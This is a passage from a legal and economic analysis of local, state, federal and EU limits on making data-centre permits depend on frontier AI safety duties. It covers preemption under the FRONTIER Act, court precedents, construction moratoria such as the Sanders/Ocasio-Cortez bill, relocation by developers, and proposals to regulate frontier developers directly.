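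These threats may have influenced states anyway. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband money influenced Virginia legislators to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for naming the onerous laws. A county that imposed a model condition would therefore have to consider the cost of a federal lawsuit and the risk to its state's funding, as well as its chance of winning.

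### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Congress could override state and local AI rules by statute, but it has struggled to agree on doing so. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

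In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), for three years the act would have overridden laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on the use or deployment of models.

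In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, shows that the draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including training it and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release. A permit that required tests before each release would regulate those acts. Some commentators thought the draft would override only frontier-safety laws like California's SB 53. Bullock doubted that a court would read it so narrowly, and noted that no existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating".

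The sponsors narrowed the override when they introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. A press release from Rep. Trahan's office, reproduced by Capitol Releases, says the change won the support of Public Knowledge, which had objected to the June draft. Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Trahan's office, would bar any state or "political subdivision of a State" from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. The override has no three-year limit.

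The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), also from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the override as targeting frontier-safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois. A court would still start with the bill's wording, which covers any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement". Towns and counties are political subdivisions, and a permit condition is a requirement. The table applies both texts to duties a permit might contain.

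| Duty in a permit | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Noise limits or minimum payments for electricity | Survives | Survives |
| Guards and access controls for rooms holding frontier model weights | Unclear | Probably survives |
| An outside assessor's certificate before weights enter the room | Unclear | Probably blocked for a developer |
| Notice to the town when somebody steals weights | Unclear | Blocked for a developer |
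| Liability cover for the theft of weights | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| The developer's own tests before releasing a model | Blocked | Probably survives, but the town could not demand the results |
| Tests by outside evaluators before release | Blocked | Blocked |

The July bill deals with information and outside checks, so its text does not rule out a duty to lock a door or even to test a model in-house. Zoning law would probably still block the testing duty in a state that follows *St. Onge*.

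The July bill would also treat similar buildings differently. It defines a developer as a company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, and excludes companies that only deploy models. A landlord such as Crusoe would not be a developer unless it had its own model, so a town could still make it hire an assessor. Amazon builds models, so it would count as a developer even at the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses. The sample condition also imposes a duty on tenants through their leases. That duty could be overridden too, because the town would be using the landlord to make a developer report a theft.

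Both texts exempt generally applicable laws, which the July bill defines as rules that do not target AI developers. The sample condition would probably not qualify, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A rule requiring every large computing site to report burglaries would be much more likely to qualify, but it would again cover the bank's server room.

A town would have less need for its own reports if the July bill became law. The bill counts any theft of frontier weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, which would close the gap in California's law. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general could ask for copies, but the bill gives towns no similar right.

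The July bill would also restrict federal landlords. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. No federal official could restrict a model on that ground in any other way. If a clause in an Energy Department lease let the department halt training after an alarming evaluation, the developer could argue that the clause was unenforceable.

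Neither version was law in early December 2026. The July bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service).

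Broadband Breakfast reports that the new summary calls for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which may help that version. A strict local condition could then survive if the final text protects towns as well as states. But someone would have to decide which rule was more protective, which would be difficult if a town required faster reports than federal law does but for fewer kinds of incident.

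### California's ban on new nuclear plants

If Congress takes over AI safety, some towns may try to justify their conditions on other grounds, such as the cost of electricity. California did something similar with nuclear power in 1976, when its legislature barred new plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. Used fuel was accumulating in pools beside the reactors, and the country had no permanent place to put it.

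Two utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison, sued. They argued that the Atomic Energy Act left nuclear safety to the federal government, which considered it safe to keep licensing plants. California answered that it was worried about cost. It said that if the pools filled up, a plant might have to shut down, and customers would have to pay for both the idle plant and replacement power.

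The Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new nuclear plants in *PG&E v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Writing for the Court, Justice Byron White agreed with the utilities that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety, apart from limited powers it had given to the states. California therefore could not have banned new plants on safety grounds. But Congress had left states their traditional authority over the need for power plants and their cost. A state assembly committee had described the nuclear waste problem as largely economic, and the Court accepted that as the reason for the ban.

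The utilities called the economic purpose a pretext. White declined to search for the legislature's true motive, because members may vote for the same law for different reasons. He also saw little point in it, since California could have refused the same plants one by one on economic grounds. He reasoned that the federal finding that plants were safe did not make them a good investment, and that Congress had not meant to promote nuclear power "at all costs".

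The opinion also shows why detailed permit conditions are legally risky. California could decide whether to have a new nuclear plant, but it could not regulate how a company built or ran one, even for reasons unrelated to safety. Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but would also have let a state refuse nuclear plants because it feared an accident.

### Judging a legislature's motive

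In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a mining company asked the Court to consider why a state had passed a law. Virginia had banned uranium mining in the 1980s, which stopped the company from working the largest known deposit in the United States. Federal law regulates uranium milling and the storage of the radioactive waste, but not mining on private land. The company argued that Virginia had banned mining in order to prevent milling and waste storage, its real concerns.

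Virginia won six to three, but no majority agreed on how to treat motive. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, did not want courts to search for hidden motives, partly because they could then uphold a law in one state and strike down an identical law in a neighbouring state, depending on what legislators had said. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others thought it enough that Congress had left mining to the states, and did not join Gorsuch's broader discussion of motive. The three dissenters argued that a state could not use its power over mining as a pretext for regulating nuclear safety.

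In 2013 a federal appeals court examined the motives behind Vermont laws that threatened to close the Vermont Yankee reactor. It struck them down after finding that legislators had acted mainly out of concern for radiological safety. The evidence included a suggestion at a legislative hearing to "find another word for safety". Judges may be less willing to search such records after *Virginia Uranium*, but a town cannot rely on that.

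No federal statute currently occupies AI safety as the Atomic Energy Act occupies nuclear safety, so a town does not have to hide its concern about AI when a court decides whether its condition is preempted. If the July bill passed, an economic purpose would help a town less than it helped California, because the bill would override conditions based on what they require rather than why the town imposed them. A duty to report stolen model weights would still be an incident-reporting duty even if the town said its purpose was to protect electricity customers.

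An economic purpose would matter more if a court concluded that Congress had taken over the whole field of frontier AI safety. Even then, the condition would have to address an economic problem. Suppose a utility built a $150 million substation for the 300-megawatt project and planned to recover the cost evenly over 12 years. If a federal safety order closed the site after four years, the utility would still have $100 million to recover. A state commission could require $100 million of collateral at the four-year mark and explain both the purpose and the amount. It could not defend a pathogen test on the same grounds, because the utility could not use the result to work out how much of the substation's cost it would recover. The test would also regulate how the developer works, much like the control over plant operations that White's opinion denied to California.

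An authority that wants to justify a condition by grid costs should therefore complete its cost study before drafting the condition. If officials discuss human extinction at a hearing and only then commission the study, they give the developer evidence that the cost rationale is a pretext.

### Using a permit to settle another dispute

Los Angeles lost a case in 1986 because it had made the renewal of a taxi franchise depend on the company settling a strike. Golden State Transit, which ran Yellow Cabs in the city, had applied for renewal when its drivers went on strike. The city council set a deadline for a settlement, the company missed it, and the franchise expired.

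In *Golden State Transit v. Los Angeles*, the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against the city. The city was entitled to regulate taxis, but federal labour law left the company and the union free to put economic pressure on each other. The city interfered with that freedom by threatening the company's franchise. In a second ruling in 1989, the Court held that the company could sue the city for damages.

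A town that withheld a data centre's occupancy certificate until a developer abandoned a model would be using its leverage much as the city did in *Golden State*. But that case was decided under federal labour law and did not establish a general rule against unrelated conditions, so the developer could win under it only if a federal statute protected its freedom to train the model. Congress has passed no such statute. A town could already break the rule in *Golden State*, however, by making a data-centre permit depend on the settlement of a strike.

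At the rate estimated earlier, a month's unlawful delay would cost the 300-megawatt site at least $240 million in income. Damages would depend on the lost profit, which would be lower, but even a small part of that $240 million could exceed a small town's annual budget.

### The market-participant exception

Preemption usually does not apply when a government is buying, selling or leasing on its own account. In 1993 the Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency require contractors on the cleanup of Boston Harbor to accept a labour agreement, because a private owner could have asked for the same thing to finish the job on time. But in 1986 the Court had stopped Wisconsin from refusing to do business with companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to punish those companies rather than to get better goods.

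A government that puts a duty in a contract may still not qualify for the market-participant exception to preemption. The Port of Los Angeles required trucking companies to sign agreements that included rules on parking and placards. In 2013 the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted both rules. The Court reasoned that the port was acting as a regulator because it had backed the agreements with criminal penalties for terminals that admitted trucks not covered by one, which no private landlord could have done.

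A county that leased its own land to a data-centre operator could therefore require guards and access controls, as a prudent landlord might. Refusing to deal with any developer that had ever released a model without outside testing would look more like Wisconsin's blacklist. The county might have trouble controlling model weights after they left its land. In 1984, four justices concluded that Alaska could not tell buyers of its timber where to process the wood after the sale.

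A zoning board cannot rely on the exception, since no private party can issue a zoning permit. A town would have a good argument for using the exception for a development agreement if it gave the developer land or money in return for the developer's promises, and a weaker one if it gave only its approval. The July bill would protect state rules on how state governments buy and use AI, but it does not mention leases of public land.

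### Compelled reports and free speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make a company speak. Courts are most lenient when the government requires a company to disclose plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Lower courts disagree about how far this leniency extends beyond advertising.

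The federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of two state laws in 2024. One required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court concluded that both requirements probably forced companies to express opinions on disputed subjects.

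A permit that required the operator to report a forced door would pose a fairly low constitutional risk, because the report would contain only facts. Requiring a developer's opinion of how likely its model was to cause a catastrophe would be riskier, especially if the county planned to publish it. The limited notice suggested earlier, which leaves out the details of the incident, would also reduce the constitutional risk.

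### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not obstruct this trade too much even where Congress has not acted. Courts usually strike down rules that favour local businesses over out-of-state ones. A rule that treats both alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on trade between states is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

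In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, although nearly all of the state's pork came from other states. The Court held that a state law's effects in other states do not by themselves make it unconstitutional. The justices disagreed about whether judges could weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral concerns. The ruling weakens an objection that a developer might raise to a safety condition, that a town in Ohio is dictating how engineers in California test a model for customers everywhere.

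Conflicting local rules would give the developer a better case. In 1959 the Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudguards on lorries, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and drivers could not easily change them at the border. A developer would face a similar problem if one county required it to test models with their safeguards removed and another banned running models without them. Counties could avoid this conflict by accepting tests that meet a recognised national standard.

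Under *Pike*, a town would also do better to defend a condition by its benefits at the site, such as fewer break-ins, than by a lower risk of national catastrophe. In the earlier example of such a catastrophe, the town's own share of the expected loss was only about $590 a year.

### National rules under the EU AI Act

European law leaves national and local authorities very little room to attach AI safety conditions to permits. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state and prevails over conflicting national law. According to its first recital, it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. In 2021, legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the draft Act could displace national rules even for AI systems on which it imposed few duties.

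The European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, including the most capable ones. A city that made planning permission depend on its own tests of a frontier model would add to the duties the Act already sets and interfere with the Commission's role. The developer could ask a national court to set the condition aside.

The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, so a government could defend stricter protection for model weights that its armed forces rely on. It also does not apply to research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. The first recital weakens the argument that governments may therefore regulate training, because it expressly mentions restrictions on development.

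National governments have more freedom over security conditions. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers data-centre operators and lets member states exceed its minimum standards, as long as their rules are consistent with other EU law. A government could therefore require operators to vet their staff and control entry to server rooms. Putting the duty on the operator would be wise, because the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

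## Construction freezes, relocation and the effect on AI risk

A permit condition binds one project at a time, whereas a moratorium in effect makes every project in a jurisdiction conditional on the government writing its rules. A county could, for example, refuse all data-centre permits until its state required frontier developers to test their models. The county would not have to write its own testing condition, but it would still need a lawful reason for the freeze.

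Most governments use freezes to gain time. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that some now adopt them before any developer has proposed a project. An early freeze keeps developers from acquiring a vested right to build under the old rules. Box Elder County's ban came too late to affect Stratos.

The Constitution limits how long a government can freeze construction without compensating landowners. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a 32-month pause on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. It said courts should weigh each pause on its facts, and suggested that one lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism. A county that froze construction until Congress passed an AI safety law could be waiting indefinitely, which would give landowners a good argument for compensation.

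### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. federal bill, is the most explicit attempt to trade construction for AI safety. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it in the Senate on 25 March, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version in June.

The Senate text covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. The 300-megawatt project would easily qualify. A large cryptocurrency mine that cooled its machines with liquid would also qualify, even if it never ran an AI model. A bank's 30-megawatt data centre with air cooling and less than 20 kilowatts available per rack would not be covered, unless the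 bank also ran AI there at scale.

Under the bill, developers could not start or continue construction or upgrades. The bill has no exemption for projects under way, so a developer with a half-finished building would have to stop work. It does not define upgrading, and its definition of a data centre includes server racks, so the government could argue that replacing old processors with new ones counts as upgrading. That would be a serious restriction, since replacing H100s with Blackwell chips roughly halves the time a site needs for a given training run. But the bill would not stop developers from training models on the computers they already had.

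The freeze would last until Congress passed one or more laws on safety, labour and the environment. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release, to ensure that they were safe and effective and did not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". Workers would have to share in the economic gains, partly through policies that prevented AI from displacing them. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities would have the power to reject them.

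Federal approval of AI products would impose a condition on AI models nationwide, and a stricter one than the lease terms in Biden's order, which set no standard for a model to pass. However, it would apply only when a company released a product, so a developer could still use an unapproved model internally, perhaps to help build the next one. The bill also has no requirement to protect model weights from theft.

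A further clause requires the new law to end the freeze expressly, so Congress would decide when the protections were good enough. But the bill's list of protections would have only political force, because one Congress cannot bind the next, and a later one could lift the freeze without passing any of them.

During the freeze, the Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and jobs. The reports would not have to cover which models a site trains or who uses the site. The Secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance.

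The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The press release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the ban as a way to stop a global race. The ban would start immediately and continue after the construction freeze ended. Hardly any country would be exempt. The EU's AI Act, for instance, does not require government approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model, and it does nothing to share AI profits with workers. American allies would therefore lose access to this hardware, while Huawei could go on making its own chips for China.

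Congress has not voted on either version. The House bill went to two committees, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists 15 sponsors, all Democrats. The bill's prospects have improved since 1 July, when *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported little support. Later that month Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, threatened a national moratorium if his party won the House (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*).

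Democrats won both chambers in November. On 17 November Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, joined other current and incoming members in calling for the bill's passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, remains firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026). The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Overriding a veto by President Trump would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

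### State and local freezes

The state freezes of 2026 have mostly been about electricity, water and pollution. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause on 14 July. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), her order halts state environmental permitting for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts, for up to a year, and directs the environmental department to identify possible new rules. Unlike the state's earlier cryptocurrency law, it applies regardless of what the computers are used for. Officials are studying the effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The state regulates frontier models separately, through the RAISE Act.

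The pause may have stopped less construction than the title of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) suggests. At Epoch AI's estimated cost, $10 billion would buy only about 345 megawatts of AI data centre, little more than the 300-megawatt project. Data Center Watch reports that large electricity users in the state were seeking connections for more than 12,000 megawatts, but that queue includes other industries, and some of its projects will probably never be built.

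Maine's legislature passed a bill that would have barred data-centre permits until November 2027. Brookings reports that the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt one project with strong local support. A freeze could avoid this problem by exempting any project that met stated standards. Developers would then have a reason to meet the standards early, and a state with the power to regulate the security of model weights could include it among them.

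Voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, approved a ban on data centres in 2026. Under California law, a city council generally cannot repeal a measure that voters adopted unless the measure allows it, so the council could not offer to lift the ban in return for safety promises.

Texas came closest to making approval conditional on providing information. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre applying to join the grid, and halted approvals until they finished (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). He extended the pause to environmental permits the next month (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026). The August order could delay about 300 large projects but does not cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause'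 on data center approvals* (2026).

A state could use a similar audit to ask who plans to train frontier models at each site. Grid planners could justify that question, but they would find it harder to justify asking how a developer tests its models.

### The cost of a month's delay

How much a government can ask for depends on what waiting would cost the developer. At Cleanview's estimated rate, the 300-megawatt site would earn $250 million to $300 million a month. If the operator had finished the site but could not open it, it would permanently lose most of that income, because the chips would go out of date while idle.

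Delay costs much less at the planning stage, before the developer has bought the chips. If the finished site would be worth $2 billion more than it cost, postponing that gain by a month costs about $17 million at a discount rate of 10% a year.

Now suppose the permit requires a $500 million letter of credit, costing $5 million a year, and another $1 million a year of reports and security audits. Over 15 years, at the same discount rate, these duties have a present value of about $46 million. Dividing by the monthly cost of delay gives the wait that would cost the developer as much as the duties:

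- at the planning stage, 46 ÷ 17 ≈ 2.7 months
- with a finished site, 46 ÷ 250 ≈ 0.18 months, or less than a week

A developer with nowhere else to build would therefore accept all the duties rather than wait three months for permission to start building. This result assumes that the project is worth $2 billion more than it costs. If it were worth only $500 million more, the developer would accept the duties only if refusing them meant a delay of almost a year.

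Most developers have somewhere else to go. If another town would approve the same project without conditions, and moving there would add a month, the developer would pay at most about $17 million to stay. It would accept the reports and audits, which cost about $8 million over the 15 years, but not the letter of credit, which costs $38 million. The town would have more bargaining power if its site offered something scarce, such as spare grid capacity, or if a state law imposed the same duties everywhere.

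The town has to write its safety terms into the permit at the planning stage, when its threat to block the data centre is weaker than it will be once the centre is built. It should therefore require the developer to meet the costly terms before the centre can open.

Duties that could delay a model's release are different, because a developer would probably train the model elsewhere rather than accept them from a county. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. A delay that cut that revenue by a tenth would cost about $270 million a month, roughly as much as leaving the whole 300-megawatt site idle.

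### How many projects opposition has stopped

Developers have reason to take the threat of delay seriously. Three organisations have published recent counts of the projects that opposition has stopped. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, also counts delayed projects. Its *Q1 2026* covers the first quarter, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the group's figures for the second. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, tracks cancellations, as Johnson (2026) describes in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. The market research service Heatmap Pro surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

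| Who counted | Period in 2026 | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Projects that local opposition blocked or delayed | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, via TechSpot | April to June | The same | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Relae, via Johnson | July to September | Projects stopped by community opposition | 16 projects, $64 billion |
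| Heatmap Pro | January to September | Investment cancelled after sustained local opposition | At least $260 billion, about half of it from July to September |

These totals can't be added together because they overlap and use different definitions. For July to September, Heatmap's figure is about twice Relae's. Heatmap considers its total an undercount, since only about 60% of projects disclose their cost.

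Of the 16 projects in Relae's count, local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five, as McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double*. Local governments therefore stopped more of them through project-by-project decisions, the kind that can carry conditions, than through general bans.

At Epoch AI's cost estimate, $260 billion would pay for about nine gigawatts, or 30 sites like the 300-megawatt project. The true capacity could be larger, because an announced cost may leave out the tenant's chips. Even so, construction has continued to grow. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* accepts that the delays and cancellations are real but argues that they are only part of what is happening. A cancellation also does not necessarily reduce the country's total computing capacity, since the developer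 may build the same capacity in another county.

### Moving the project, or part of it

xAI's expansion from Memphis into Mississippi shows that a company can change regulators without closing anything. xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 across the state line in Southaven. In January 2026 it announced a $20 billion data centre in Southaven as well. The Memphis permit may not have caused the move, since the company also needed land and power, and it kept its Memphis sites. But the computers in Memphis could now run on electricity from turbines that Memphis did not regulate.

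A frontier developer could divide its work in a similar way. If one county made testing a condition of training models there, the developer could train them in the next county and use its site in the first only to run trained models for customers. The first county would still have the noise and water use but no influence over training. A duty to protect model weights would be harder to avoid this way, because running a model requires a copy of its weights.

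Developers can also build abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The announcement came more than a year before New York's pause, so state freezes did not cause it, but it shows that foreign sites are a real alternative. The Sanders bill would stop the export of chips to such a site, which a state has no power to do. Moving abroad could increase some risks, because a foreign government might gain access to the building where a developer kept its model weights.

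A larger gap is that a freeze on new construction would not limit training at existing data centres. Amazon's New Carlisle site has 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. If that power ran Blackwell chips at the speeds assumed earlier, the site could reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about a day and a half, so developers could train one covered model after another there during a freeze.

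Better algorithms would also keep making the existing hardware more useful. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, which is equivalent to a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Frontier training runs have also been using about five times more computing each year. Together these make a 14-fold gain. Suppose a national freeze held the computing in each training run constant for a year but left research on algorithms unaffected. Developers would make a year's worth of algorithmic gains and no hardware gains, so the freeze would set them back by

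12 × (1 − ln 2.8 ÷ ln 14) ≈ 7 months

The delay would be shorter if companies moved existing computers from serving customers to training, or if AI tools had sped up research on algorithms since 2024. It would be longer if researchers ran short of computing power for their experiments. A freeze in a single state would have far less effect, because developers could build in other states.

### Whether a freeze would make AI safer

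Sanders wants to slow AI down so that democracy has "a chance to catch up". His bill's findings quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. If the danger is anywhere near that large, a seven-month delay could be very valuable, provided governments used it to write and enforce safety rules. The freeze would also give the industry a reason to want those rules, since it could not build without them, but companies might find it cheaper to lobby for repeal.

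Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI oppose the bill. They fear it would associate AI safety with left-wing politics, and with complaints about water and electricity that they find unconvincing. They expect this would make it harder to regulate frontier models later, or to agree on a treaty limiting them.

The evidence for this fear is mixed. Brookings finds that local opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican, has supported a moratorium in South Carolina, and a Republican governor imposed the one in Texas. The federal bill looks more partisan, since it has no Republican sponsors. Its supporters describe the danger in different ways. Sanders's press release mentioned the future of humanity, while *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) refers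 to "long-term economic and social stability". Ocasio-Cortez's wording may attract more voters, but it moves the argument away from catastrophic risk.

Other safety advocates would rather join the movement against data centres. One proposal would add to a county's ban a clause forbidding companies to supply untested AI models there. Its supporters would welcome a legal challenge because the case would make people ask what an untested model is. A court would very likely strike the clause down as a zoning rule, and the county's taxpayers would pay for the case. A resolution urging Congress to require testing would raise the same question with almost no legal risk.

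Opponents also warn that slowing the leading American developers would help their rivals, including Chinese companies and groups that publish their models' weights, which anyone can then run without safeguards. A short freeze would probably not cost the United States its lead in hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the country had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. But the Sanders bill has no end date, and a freeze lasting years while Congress argued over labour policy could erase that lead.

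AI abilities could also jump suddenly when the freeze ended, if companies had stockpiled better chips in the meantime. Large sites take a long time to build, which would make the increase more gradual, but companies could shorten that time by securing land and power during the freeze. A government worried about a jump would therefore need to lift the freeze in stages.

Brookings argues that moratoria cannot replace oversight. It doubts that local and state measures will slow projects already under way, and thinks longer bans would threaten the digital economy if legislators draft them too broadly. It prefers audits, reporting requirements and protection for electricity customers, but accepts that a freeze can help if officials use the time to gather information and negotiate.

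*How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) gives officials policies and questions drawn from 17 existing guides, including one from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, on how to recognise a data-centre application behind a vague label such as "technology park". A town could also use a moratorium to draft a security condition, find an assessor and record why the condition protects its residents, since it would have much less time to do so after an application arrived.

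A different objection comes from the left. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium a "massive strategic blunder" and argues for democratic control over how AI develops. It predicts that a freeze would concentrate wealth further. That could well happen if a shortage made existing data centres more profitable, because the largest technology companies own many of them. The bill's sponsors could reply that their freeze would not end until workers shared the gains and communities could veto new sites. But the owners would keep the extra profit until Congress passed laws guaranteeing both.

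### Regulating developers directly

Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law aimed at frontier developers. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer whose new model was much stronger than the last would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next.

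Such a law would apply to a developer wherever in the United States it trained its models, so the developer could not avoid the rules by moving to another county. It would also cover some internal uses that the product approvals in the Sanders bill would miss. The 300-megawatt site could open on schedule, and a hospital's AI data centre would not have to wait for Congress to settle a dispute about frontier models. The waiting period would delay a developer by two or three months once its own model had become much more capable. The year-long freeze in the earlier estimate would delay developers by about seven months whether or not their models were dangerous.

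Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The concern is that a leading company would help write rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. A high threshold for training compute would exempt most of those rivals, and the waiting period would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, which could be Anthropic. Still, the criticism is a good reason for Congress not to let Anthropic or its competitors choose the evaluators.

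Direct regulation would also need skilled inspectors and reliable ways to check where training takes place. A building inspector can see whether construction has stopped, but few people outside an AI developer can tell whether the company has started using a new model to design the next one. A federal law on frontier models also needs the agreement of Congress and probably the president, whereas a county can often freeze construction within weeks.

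The threat of a freeze could help a law like Amodei's pass. Pallone, who is likely to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee from January, has threatened to halt construction unless there are guardrails on AI. A national freeze would cost the industry far more than a county's could, and developers could not escape it by moving to another state. Companies that stand to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a month on each finished but idle site might find outside tests and a 90-day wait cheaper than a freeze.
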